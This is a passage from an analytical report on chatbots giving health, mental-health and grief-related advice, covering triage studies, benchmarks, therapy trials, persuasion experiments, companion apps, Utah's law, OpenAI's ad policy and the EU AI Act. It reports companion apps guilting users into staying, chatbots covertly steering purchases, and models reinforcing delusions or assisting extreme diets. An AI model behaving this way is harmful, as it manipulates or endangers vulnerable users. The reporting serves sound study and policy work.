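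ChatGPT Health underestimated more than half of the emergencies it was tested on, Advisory Board reports. It also sent people to a doctor unnecessarily in 64.8% of the non-urgent cases, according to *ChatGPT Health 'under-triaged' half of medical emergencies in a new study*. For example, it told a patient with a three-day sore throat to see a doctor within 48 hours, though the patient could have stayed at home. Making the chatbot more cautious in all cases would lead it to underestimate fewer emergencies but send more people to a doctor unnecessarily.

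OpenAI replied that it was still improving the model before a wider release, and that the product is meant to be used with follow-up questions. The point about follow-up questions is a fair criticism of a test based on single replies, but it would be more persuasive if OpenAI could show that the chatbot asks the right ones when a frightened user leaves out the important symptom.

Two other 2026 studies show how much the choice of questions affects the score. Nicholas Tiller put 250 questions to five chatbots. Just over half of the answers were correct, and Tiller considered a fifth of the wrong ones dangerous, according to Cha's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope in study*. But Tiller's team worded the questions to push the models towards misinformation, as CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* explains. Pennsylvania State University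 researchers looked at real-world health queries and found about 76% of answers accurate, according to ICT&health's *AI chatbots still fall short as digital doctors* (2026). Neither figure is reassuring, though Tiller's is better evidence of how chatbots handle leading questions than of how they perform in ordinary use.

### Answers about mental health

OpenAI released MentalHealthBench, a test for conversations about mental health, in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), earlier tests concentrated on emergencies and left a gap around conversations about everyday stress, difficult relationships or supporting somebody else. The gap was serious because most sensitive conversations are of this kind.

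MentalHealthBench has 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages, ranging from everyday to emergency. The simulated users include teenagers, adults and carers. More than 80 licensed experts from 22 countries helped write 5,262 weighted criteria for grading the replies, according to DoNews' news brief *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026). Each criterion describes something a reply should do or avoid, and its weight sets how much it counts towards the score. For example, in a conversation about a bereaved parent who has stopped eating, noticing the weight loss might count for more than a sympathetic opening.

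The obvious objection is that OpenAI built a test that its own models will take. Publishing it openly helps, since rivals and critics can inspect the criteria and run their own models. Outsiders have already used OpenAI's earlier test, HealthBench, which has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) draws on 610 of those conversations that clinicians judged relevant to mental health. It compared 20 models, using AI judges from three vendors so that no company's model did all the marking, and found the leading models statistically tied.

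Even with independent marking, the criteria can miss unsafe advice. HealthBench deducts points only for unsafe statements that a clinician wrote down for that conversation, as Draelos and colleagues point out, and there are endless ways to give bad advice. MentalHealthBench averages about four criteria per conversation, compared with about ten for HealthBench. If MentalHealthBench scores replies the same way, a reply could meet every criterion and still contain a dangerous sentence that nobody foresaw.

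Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) reports that the psychologists and psychiatrists who rate chatbot replies for developers rarely agree on what is safe. A high score may therefore mean that a model has learned one panel's preferences.

Tests by other groups suggest that the models have improved. *K-Bench* (2026) reports that models perform remarkably well in long simulated conversations about high-risk subjects, including substance misuse, and the research organisation Transluce found recent models significantly safer in a crisis than the GPT-4o generation. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports that chatbots spot distress well but often fail to refer users to help. All of this evidence concerns what chatbots write, and clinical trials are needed to establish whether people feel better afterwards.

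### Therabot and later trials

Researchers at Dartmouth College built Therabot, a therapy chatbot, and tested it in a trial that Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. According to SmarterArticles, the researchers randomly assigned 210 adults to four weeks with Therabot or to a waiting list. The participants had significant symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder.

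In the Therabot group, depression symptoms fell by about 51%, anxiety symptoms by 31% and eating disorder concerns by 19%. These figures include any improvement that would have happened anyway, so they do not show how much better Therabot was than waiting. Participants also described a bond with the software comparable to what people report with human therapists.

A waiting list is also an easy comparison to beat, because people on it know they are getting nothing yet, while those being treated have the attention and hope that come with a new treatment. Clinicians monitored the Therabot participants and could step in, so the trial tested the software and staff together. The public cannot download Therabot, and most companies that offer a general assistant have nobody doing what those clinicians did.

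In March 2026, Jun-Seok Sohn and colleagues combined the results of 39 randomised trials of mental health chatbots. Across 38 of them, with 7,401 participants, chatbots reduced depression by 0.31 standard deviations relative to the comparison groups, and anxiety by 0.28. The effect on depression is small. The average chatbot user ended up better off than about 62% of the comparison group, where 50% would mean no effect. The researchers judged 35 of the 39 trials to be at high risk of bias, mostly because participants know whether they are talking to a chatbot. They also found signs that depression trials with disappointing results had gone unpublished.

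The benefit may not last. A 2024 study by Zhong and colleagues found no substantial effect on depression or anxiety after three months. There is also little evidence about the kind of model people now use. Yining Hua and colleagues reviewed 160 studies of mental health chatbots from 2020 to 2024. Only 16% of the studies on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, had tested whether symptoms improved, compared with 47% of all 160.

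This evidence supports at most half of Reason Foundation's claim that Nevada may be denying its residents a safe and effective treatment. Some chatbots probably relieve mild or moderate symptoms for a few weeks when used under supervision, but the trials provide very little evidence about whether unsupervised use is safe.

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, put these questions to its outside advisers on digital health in November 2025. The advisers considered hypothetical devices, including a chatbot that a doctor would prescribe to an adult with depression, and human oversight was one of their main concerns. They also discussed how such a device would detect suicidality, a subject Moen (2026) covers in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*. Their advice does not bind the FDA, and it concerns products meant to treat a condition. It would therefore do little for someone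 who confides in a general assistant not sold as treatment.

### Rare but serious errors

Average scores can hide the answers that matter most. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, rated a dozen real ChatGPT conversations about medical problems. Fowler reports in *Doctor warns ChatGPT’s medical advice swings from ‘perfect 10’ to ‘scary’* that Wachter's ratings ranged from a "perfect 10" to "scary". Users cannot easily tell which kind of answer they have received, because both are fluent and confident.

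At this scale, a low error rate still affects many people. Draelos and colleagues calculate that if 5% of answers were unsafe, chatbots would give American patients more than two million unsafe answers a month. This is a rough estimate. They assume one question per person each month, which is probably too few, and use an error rate from questions they chose because a bad answer could do harm. A current model might give unsafe answers a fifth as often and still give hundreds of thousands a month.

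Existing trials are too small to detect harm this rare. About half of the 210 people in the Therabot trial used the chatbot. Even if none of them had come to serious harm, the true rate could have been nearly 3%. In August 2026, Alexander Diel and colleagues reviewed 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots. They catalogued 22 types of harm but could not establish how often problems such as false information or flattery occur or how much they affect users.

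Defenders of limited answers reasonably reply that refusal also causes rare, serious harm, and that nobody counts it. A man who gets no answer about his chest pain and goes back to bed will not appear in any study of unsafe replies. This is a good reason to measure both kinds of harm, but it does not justify assuming that they cancel out.

### A trial that would settle the question

The trial would need about 14,000 adults with a health worry, a drinking or gambling problem, or a recent bereavement, none of them in immediate danger. Researchers would randomly assign each person to one of three groups. The first would use a current general assistant that answers within limits. The second would use the same assistant, restricted to general information and referrals. The third would use whatever they normally use other than a chatbot. All three groups would have the same emergency procedure,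 since it would be unethical to withhold help from someone in danger.

After six months, clinicians who did not know which group a person had been in would assess symptoms. The researchers would use medical records to check who got the care they needed and how late. Delay is a real possibility, since Cha reports that 14% of people in one group studied said they would use a chatbot instead of seeing a physician. The researchers would also count hospital admissions, overdoses, suicide attempts and deaths in every group, including people who received no advice.

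The trial would need about 4,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious harm from 0.5% to 1%. A trial of that size would be expensive, but far more people already ask ChatGPT about their health each day. An independent body should run the trial and record every change to the model, because Tessa went wrong after a vendor altered it.

If the first group recovered better than the second and came to no more serious harm, a general ban on advice would be hard to defend. If the first group came to more harm or took longer to get treatment, supporters of a ban would have much stronger evidence than they have now. If the first two groups did about the same, the advice would be adding little, and operators could drop it with little loss to users.

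## The case for allowing advice but barring sales and persuasion

The assistant in such a trial would have nothing to sell, which people who take the third position think matters more than whether it gives advice. They would let a chatbot discuss a relapse or a death, and even recommend what to do next, but would forbid anyone to use the conversation to profit from the person's vulnerability.

Suppose a widow asks what a funeral costs. A charity's chatbot and a funeral company's chatbot could quote her the same figures, but the company earns more if she chooses an expensive coffin, and she is too distressed to compare prices. Under a ban on selling, regulators would not have to decide whether consoling her amounts to therapy, as officials in Illinois might. They would have to decide what counts as selling, which is easy when a chatbot promotes a coffin but harder when a companion app asks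 her to stay a little longer.

### How well chatbots sell

The most direct evidence comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), an experiment in which 2,012 regular ebook readers chose a title from a real catalogue. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a reader choosing blindly would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time. Afterwards they asked the readers whether the system had favoured any books, and which.

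| How readers met the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search results, near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

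Replacing the search page with a chatbot did not significantly change the share of people who chose a sponsored book. That share more than doubled when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people. It fell slightly when they added labels, but the drop could be due to chance. A rule that only requires companies to label sales pitches would therefore protect few people once the pitch is part of the conversation.

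Someone steered towards one novel over another loses very little, whereas someone steered towards a particular loan can lose much more. Readers could swap their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by only about five percentage points in the groups that had faced active persuasion.

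Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) that AI is more persuasive than professional persuaders in text conversations. In three of their experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal, discussed it with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. On a 100-point scale, AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In a fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more than people who had chatted about something neutral, and those who talked to AI gave about 21p more than that neutral group.

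AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from the quantity of information it gives. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell who was making things up. A bereaved person who is sleeping badly is unlikely to check that many claims about a savings plan.

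At follow-up, typically ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A follow-up of the donors after about four and a half months found no effect on a new donation. This fading is reassuring about opinions but much less so about sales, because someone who signs a loan agreement after a ten-minute chat still owes the money after the enthusiasm has gone.

Covert persuasion over a longer period did surprisingly little in the study by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 registered voters in three American states a custom-built assistant. For eight weeks, some of the assistants argued against their user's view of universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved support for a proposal to pay $1,500 a month by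 an estimated 1 percentage point, which could be chance. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

One reason is that the subject seldom came up, and four in ten people with the persuasive assistant never saw it mention the policy. Someone who talks to a companion app every night about betting would give it an opening each time. But more openings might not make it more persuasive. Participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those whose chats offered the fewest, yet they were no more persuaded.

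Neither Hackenburg and colleagues nor Velez and colleagues tested people in distress, and neither did the book experiment. The FCA's account of how stress affects decisions suggests that distressed people would be easier to sell to, but nobody has measured by how much. An ethics committee would be very unlikely to approve an experiment that sold loans to recently bereaved people, but it might approve a version of the book experiment that compared readers bereaved in the past year with similar readers who were not.

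### Companion apps that discourage goodbyes

A companion app can profit from a user's weak moment without advertising anything, because its income often depends on how long people stay. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp held short conversations with six apps, using GPT-4o to play the user, and then said goodbye 200 times to each. In five of the apps, 37.4% of replies to the goodbyes put emotional pressure on the user to stay. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai.

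Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving early, and others hinted at a secret or role-played grabbing the user's arm. The sixth app, Flourish, did none of this. It is a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal commitment to a social purpose, and it sold no premium extras at the time. One app is not enough to prove that the business model explains the difference, but it shows that a companion app can let users leave without these tactics.

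The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults who had chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes. After an ordinary goodbye, people stayed an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. When the chatbot replied that it wanted to say one more thing, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Curiosity explained much of this, and anger explained some of the replies to the more aggressive lines, but enjoyment explained none of it. In a sample of people who kept writing, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

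An extra minute does little harm to the paid volunteers in the study, none of whom was opening the app every night because they were alone at home. De Freitas and colleagues also found that pressure made people more likely to say they would abandon the app, so companies have some commercial reason to stop. That reason is weakest for the most effective tactic, the "one more thing" line. Only 4% of those who stayed after it reacted negatively, compared with about a third of those who stayed after the chatbot "grabbed" them. A ban on advertising would not cover these tactics, so an exclusion for sensitive conversations would also have to cover attempts to keep the user talking.

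### Utah's law on mental health chatbots

Utah regulates what companies do with these conversations. Chapter 13-72a of the Utah Code, *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health*, took effect on May 7, 2025. It covers chatbots that generate their own replies and hold conversations like those a client would have in confidence with a therapist, but only if the supplier presents the chatbot as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or a reasonable person would believe that it can. It excludes scripted meditation tools and software that only matches people with human therapists.

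The chatbot must disclose that it is AI before anyone first uses it, when a user returns after more than seven days, and whenever a user asks. The supplier may not sell or share a user's identifiable health information or anything the user types. This ban does not cover health information that a healthcare provider requests with the user's consent, that goes to the user's health plan at the user's request, or that a contractor needs to make the chatbot work. A contractor that receives this information must follow federal health privacy rules.

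The chatbot may advertise a product in conversation if it clearly labels the advertisement and discloses any sponsorship or business tie. But the supplier may not use what the user types to decide:

- whether to show an advertisement, unless it is for the chatbot itself;
- which product to advertise;
- how to present the advertisement.

Under the third position, a supplier can still earn money from advertising, but it cannot show a user an advertisement for a loan because that user has just mentioned gambling debts. An outsider could check compliance by holding many pairs of conversations, identical except that one of each pair mentions a death in the family, and comparing the advertisements shown. Velez and colleagues suggest auditing chatbots' replies to detect covert political persuasion, and the same method should work for advertisements.

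The exception for the chatbot itself is a weakness because it appears to let a supplier offer a paid upgrade on the night a user describes a relapse, as long as the supplier does not tailor the wording. The chapter also sensibly lets a chatbot recommend counselling from a licensed professional, even a specific one, but the clause does not distinguish a therapist who pays for the recommendation from one who does not.

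Neither addiction nor bereavement appears in the chapter. An app for people trying to stop gambling would probably qualify, since clinicians treat gambling disorder as a mental health condition. An app for ordinary grief might not qualify, and an insurer's customer-service bot would not. The state's consumer protection division can fine a supplier up to $2,500 per violation, and a court can order the supplier to give up the money it made.

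A supplier can also gain a defence by filing a safety policy with the state under a separate part of Utah's code, section 58-60-118 (reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Mental health chatbots*). The policy must state the chatbot's purpose and limits and describe how the supplier involves licensed therapists, responds to acute danger, and puts users' mental health and safety ahead of "engagement metrics or profit". The supplier must also keep records of the underlying models, training data, privacy compliance, data sharing and continuing safety work, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025). To use the defence, the supplier must show that it was following its policy at the time of the alleged violation.

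The protection applies only when the state accuses a supplier of unlawful or unprofessional conduct under its licensing law. It does not excuse a breach of the advertising rules or protect against a negligence claim from an injured user. The policy must also describe testing to ensure that the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed professional. Trials of therapy chatbots have so far been much too small to show this for rare harms, so the state may have to accept weaker evidence or turn most suppliers away.

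### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in February 2026 for US adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. Two years earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling", according to *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The centre doubts that a chatbot can tell which of billions of personal questions are sensitive, and wants regulators to ban paid influence over answers.

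OpenAI promised in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) to keep advertisements away from "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics", and said it would "expand responsibly" as its safeguards matured. According to AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were* (2026), OpenAI gave no details about what responsible advertising on those subjects would look like.

Part of the expansion came within two months, in April 2026, when OpenAI stopped blocking advertisements by default in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice, according to the changelog in its *Ad policies*. It still barred them from sensitive conversations. Search Engine Journal points out in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) that the February announcement still contains the broader promise. OpenAI's help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, instead refers to "personal health".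 Under that wording, an advertisement may now appear with a general question about blood pressure tablets, but should not appear with a question about the user's own serious illness.

In July, the marketing software company SE Ranking found advertisements on 28.69% of the commercial healthcare prompts it tried. These prompts were shopping-style queries, so the figure does not show that OpenAI broke its rule.

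The current text, dated November 20, 2026, lists grief as an example of "personal vulnerability", alongside loneliness, relationship distress and serious financial hardship, but it doesn't list addiction. OpenAI does exclude conversations about gambling, but it classes them as "brand unsafe", a category meant to protect advertisers' reputations. The same entry covers requests for instructions on, or promotion of, smoking, vaping and drinking, so it is a poor fit for someone trying to stop. A person describing their own drinking problem would have to rely on the clause about sensitive health conditions. OpenAI could remove the doubt by adding "addiction" to the examples of personal vulnerability.

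OpenAI also considers whether a sensitive subject is central to the conversation, and warns that "a passing reference alone" may not be enough to exclude advertisements. If the insurer's customer typed the same message into ChatGPT, the death and the betting might count as passing references in a question about paperwork. Whether software can reliably recognise such a message is a separate question.

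OpenAI also bars advertisements for gambling, alcohol, tobacco and debt settlement, and its *Commerce policies* exclude gambling services from its shopping listings. In the US, approved companies may advertise personal loans and investment services, but government bodies may not advertise at all, even with public service announcements. A state helpline for people who want to stop smoking therefore could not advertise to ChatGPT's users.

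OpenAI says advertisements run on separate systems and don't influence ChatGPT's answers. If that holds, the book experiment is encouraging, because placement alone had little effect there. Personalisation is a weaker point, because with the setting on, OpenAI may use past chats and memories to choose advertisements. The company doesn't share those chats with advertisers, but it doesn't promise on its help page that a conversation about a death won't affect the advertisement shown beside a recipe the next day. Utah forbids using conversations to choose advertisements in this way for the chatbots its law covers.

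### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

European law goes further in one respect, since it applies to any kind of AI system and carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to *EU AI Act prohibited practices*. Two of the bans in Article 5, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, are relevant here. Both have applied since February 2, 2025.

Article 5(1)(a) prohibits subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort someone's behaviour, or are intended to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead to a decision they would not otherwise have made and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The prohibition protects everyone equally, so a bereaved or addicted person does not have to belong to a vulnerable group to be covered.

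Article 5(1)(b) prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to a person's "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". Here too, the ban applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. Neither grief nor addiction is on the list. Holla, a law firm, argues in *The AI Act explained* that "vulnerabilities" should include emotional susceptibility, but the susceptibility must still arise from one of the listed causes.

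A severe, long-standing addiction might count as a disability, and gambling debts could amount to a specific economic situation. Grief is harder to classify. A widow left poor or isolated could point to her circumstances, but a comfortably off man whose only difficulty is heartbreak would struggle to. Galli and Novelli propose a broader reading, in which "specific social situation" would include the vulnerability they see in every interaction between a person and an AI system. That would cover grief, but it would also cover everyone else who uses an AI system, which makes it hard to see why legislators included a list.

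The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* suggest that Article 5(1)(a) is the more promising route. They describe a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and could contribute to suicidal behaviour, and a chatbot that exploits emotional dependency in advertisements to push people into seriously harmful financial decisions. The provider does not have to have intended the harm. But the guidelines are not binding, as Germany's Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*, and each case depends on its facts.

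Ordinary selling remains legal under the Act. Recital 29 states that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* says a system is likely to stay within "lawful persuasion" if it is transparent, allows free and informed consent, and follows the relevant law. A chatbot that openly recommends an expensive coffin to a widow would probably meet that test. Article 5 could apply to the worst companion apps, but it is a poor substitute for a rule against selling to the bereaved.

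### Persuasion that people want

The main objection to barring persuasion is that people often need it. A smoker may want a chatbot to argue against smoking when a craving starts, and someone with chest pain may need a push to call an ambulance. The persuasive abilities that raised 21p for Save the Children could presumably also get a drinker to keep a clinic appointment. Paid products such as nicotine patches can help too.

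Supporters could reply that welcome persuasion differs from exploitation in who gains, whether the user chose the goal, and whether the chatbot is open about its aim. The smoker gains, asked for the help, and knows what the chatbot is doing, so the persuasion is clearly welcome. The chatbot may even argue against what the smoker wants at that moment, because the smoker asked it to and can tell it to stop.

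A rule that nobody but the user may benefit from a recommendation would exclude a good deal of useful help. The maker of nicotine patches, for example, profits when a smoker quits. A better test is whether the operator would make the same recommendation if it earned nothing from it. An auditor could check this by comparing what the chatbot recommends with and without a sponsor.

The bar on persuasion needs an exception for emergencies, because people in danger may not have chosen any goal. If a man wants to sleep off his chest pain, the chatbot should try to change his mind even though he hasn't asked anyone to. The exception should be limited to urging the person to get help. Otherwise, a company could describe almost any sales pitch as concern for the customer's welfare.

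Disclosure is the weakest of the three safeguards. Labels made no significant difference in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues. In the study of political views, participants readily recognised that the openly persuasive chatbot was trying to change their minds, but it still succeeded. Disclosure should not be enough to excuse a pitch that the user never asked for and that enriches the operator, though hiding the aim should be enough to condemn any pitch.

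The test also allows some harmful advice. If a gambler asks for a betting system to win back the week's losses, a chatbot that supplies one earns nothing extra, serves a goal the user chose, and hides nothing, so a ban on selling would not stop it. Anyone who takes the third position still needs limits on advice like those in the second.

### The test applied to the insurer's customer

Explaining how to claim on the mother's policy involves no persuasion. The test matters for anything the chatbot adds to that explanation, and for how a companion app might use the news of the death and the betting.

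| What the chatbot does | Who gains | Did the user choose the goal? | Is the aim open? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests the insurer's investment product for the payout | Mainly the insurer | No | Yes, if labelled | Unacceptable |
| Quotes for cover on an inherited house when the customer asks | Both | Yes | Yes | Acceptable |
| Mentions a gambling helpline once | The customer | No | Yes | Acceptable as an offer |
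| Keeps urging the customer to let a sister hold the payout | The customer, probably | No | Yes | Acceptable only if the customer wants that help |
| As a companion app, answers "goodnight" with a hint about the mother | The operator | No, the user is leaving | No | Unacceptable |

The objection is to raising the investment product now, when the customer has just mentioned a death and a relapse and asked only about a claim. This applies even if the product is good. The customer can consider the product later, and the insurer loses little by waiting.

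None of the three sets of rules would clearly prevent that pitch. Utah's law does not cover an insurer's bot, OpenAI's policy governs advertisements in ChatGPT, and the EU's Act would not normally apply to a British insurer dealing with a customer in Britain. The FCA expects firms to treat vulnerable customers fairly, but the insurer would have to turn that into an instruction its software can follow, perhaps "If a customer mentions a recent death or a gambling problem, offer no products unless the customer asks for one."

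The insurer would have to apply the instruction to its marketing department too. Otherwise, the chatbot could say nothing about investments while the insurer records that a payout is due and emails the customer an investment offer three weeks later. The insurer could follow the model of Utah's ban on using what people type to choose advertisements, and extend it to every message it sends the customer.

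## Do systems recognise risk and act on it?

An instruction to offer no products after a death or a relapse works only if the insurer's software recognises that the customer has mentioned either event. A chatbot that answers within limits also has to distinguish a student's question about sedatives from one typed by a man in withdrawal. Every policy except a ban that removes the product altogether needs software that detects risk and a chatbot that then responds usefully.

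### How software spots a sensitive conversation

The simplest method is a keyword list. The insurer's staff enter words such as "died", "funeral" and "betting", and the software flags any message that contains one. It would catch the customer's message about the policy, but it would also flag "my phone died before I could upload the form" and miss "I lost Mum in March and I'm back on the horses". Staff can write more careful rules, such as one that flags messages where a word for a relative appears close to a word for death. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) applies explicit rules to mental-health chatbots, with clinicians leading the work. A big advantage of rules is that anyone can read them afterwards and see why the software flagged a message.

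A trained classifier instead learns which patterns of words indicate risk from thousands of messages that people have labelled as risky or safe. It then scores each new message, say from 0 to 1, and flags those above a threshold. It can catch "back on the horses" even if nobody listed the phrase, as long as the training examples included something similar.

Good examples of messages that signal risk are hard to find. Researchers most often use social media posts, according to *MHDash* (2026), and a post to strangers about wanting to die reads very differently from half a sentence on the subject in a message about paperwork. Reliable labels are even scarcer. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2026) pooled 12 public mental health datasets into 239,606 messages. Only about 0.5% had labels, and the team discarded those because so many were wrong.

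An operator can also give the conversation to a second language model, along with written definitions of each kind of risk. Arnaiz-Rodriguez's team asked three models to give each message one of six crisis labels or "no crisis", with a short explanation. The six labels covered thoughts of suicide, self-harm, acute anxiety, thoughts of violence, drug or alcohol problems (including withdrawal), and other dangerous risks. The team compared the models with four human experts on 206 messages. The best model, GPT-4o mini, scored 0.65 for agreement with the experts, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The experts' agreement with one another was only 0.55. When one expert labelled a message an anxiety crisis, another saw no crisis about half the time, and no detector can be very accurate where experts disagree about the right label.

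All three methods can judge one message at a time, and some people never send a message that looks alarming by itself. A running score deals with this by carrying risk forward from turn to turn. In a simple version:

running score = 0.8 × previous running score + score of the new message

Suppose three messages score 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The running score is multiplied by 0.8 before each new score is added, so older messages count for less. It goes from 0.30 to 0.54 to 0.83, and a threshold of 0.7 flags the third message even though each score is well below the threshold. But mildly gloomy messages about a bad week can also trigger the flag. If each scored 0.15, the thirteenth in a row would do so.

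It is also hard to say when a system should have flagged a risk. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) tested a detection system on 400 multi-turn conversations in which psychologists had rated each user message in context. The system and the psychologists first flagged risk on the same turn in only 55.3% of the 264 unsafe conversations.

### Why most flags are false

Sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom the software flags. Specificity is the share of people not at risk whom it leaves alone. Precision, the share of flagged people who are truly at risk, depends on both and also on how common the risk is (its prevalence):

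precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

OpenAI reported that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the same share of a million weekly users were at risk, that would be 1,500 people. Software with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% would flag 1,350 of them and miss 150. It would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people. Only about 12% of the 11,335 flags would be correct.

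Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. The rates below are assumptions too, chosen to show the size of the trade.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | True flags | Missed | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 97% | 95% | 1,455 | 45 | 49,925 | 3% |
| As above | 90% | 99% | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Stricter | 70% | 99.9% | 1,050 | 450 | 999 | 51% |

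The stricter threshold removes nine tenths of the false flags but triples the number of people missed. Whether it is the better choice depends on what a flag triggers. If the software only withholds an advertisement, the looser threshold is fine, since nearly all of the 51,380 people it flags lose nothing else. Alerting the relatives of 51,380 people to reach 1,455 would be unacceptable, and handing over conversations at that threshold would require staff to take on every one that was flagged.

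An operator can therefore run one detector with a low threshold for stopping sales, a higher one for mentioning a helpline, and the highest for contacting a third party. Supporters of the third position could make more of this advantage. A bar on selling can work even with a detector too poor to support a promise to bring in a person.

A specificity of 99% is also harder to achieve than it sounds, because the calculation counts people over a week rather than single conversations. Someone who has 20 conversations in that week, each with a 0.1% chance of a false flag, has about a 2% chance of being falsely flagged at least once.

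Published accuracy figures seldom account for how rare the risk is. If 5% of users were at risk, as might happen in an app for people with depression, the same software would have a precision of 83%. Risk is far more common in researchers' datasets. About 40% of the messages in Arnaiz-Rodriguez's test set had a crisis label, and two thirds of the conversations in *Risk Governance* were unsafe. Precision measured on either dataset would fall sharply in a general assistant, where risk is rarer.

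Specificity should carry over better, but small samples cannot measure it precisely enough. *Risk Governance* reports a sensitivity of 0.91 and a specificity of 1.00 for self-harm. Even if a system raised no false alarms in 400 safe conversations, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 0.75%, or roughly 7,500 false flags per million users.

Measured precision also depends on whose judgement counts as correct. For threats to other people, it fell from 0.84 to 0.55 when the researchers switched to a majority vote of their raters.

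### Obvious danger and indirect signs

Chatbots have become much better at responding to people who say plainly that they are in danger. The largest test, published in August 2026 by the San Francisco nonprofit Transluce, covered 77 variants of models released between May 2024 and July 2026 by eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The researchers simulated 157 users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and generated more than 50,000 conversations. Automated judges scored each conversation for 14 behaviours that the researchers had defined with over 30 clinical experts. Half of the behaviours have well-understood effects on people in crisis, and the rest are more exploratory.

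The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of conversations. The newest models did so much less often, but their rates still ranged from about 2% to 36%.

Much of the remaining failure occurred when the user asked for help with a task. Recent models would often write a short story about a suicide whose details matched the user's own life, or help with a farewell note to the family. Models "aren't great at detecting that", Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, says in Axios' *Study*. The insurer's customer is in much less danger, but also mentions the trouble in passing while asking for something practical.

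Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* reports that the company mpathic found a similar divide between obvious and subtle risk. For its suicide test, 50 licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns each. A separate test covered eating disorders, with some signs presented as dieting, discipline or fitness. The six models generally handled explicit suicide risk. All six did worse on eating disorders, where they missed subtle but critical clues.

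Mpathic's co-founder, Danielle Schlosser, gives the example of someone asking for help to plan a diet of 500 calories a day. A model trained to be agreeable tends to help, much as Tessa gave out a calorie limit in 2023. Leading AI laboratories pay mpathic to improve their models, so the company has an interest both in finding problems and in keeping its clients happy. However, Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) raises a similar concern. The organisation tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI for use by teenagers. It acknowledged improvements on explicit suicide and self-harm content, but judged all four unsafe across the wider range of conditions that affect young people.

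People in distress may also ask a factual question, for instance about an overdose, without saying why. All five models in Arnaiz-Rodriguez's study had trouble with such messages. They were more likely to answer neutrally and made little attempt to find out whether the person was safe. The models were small or older, and the study tested them on single messages with no conversation history. Someone asking about an overdose may be a worried parent, so asking a question back would often be better than refusing or answering in full.

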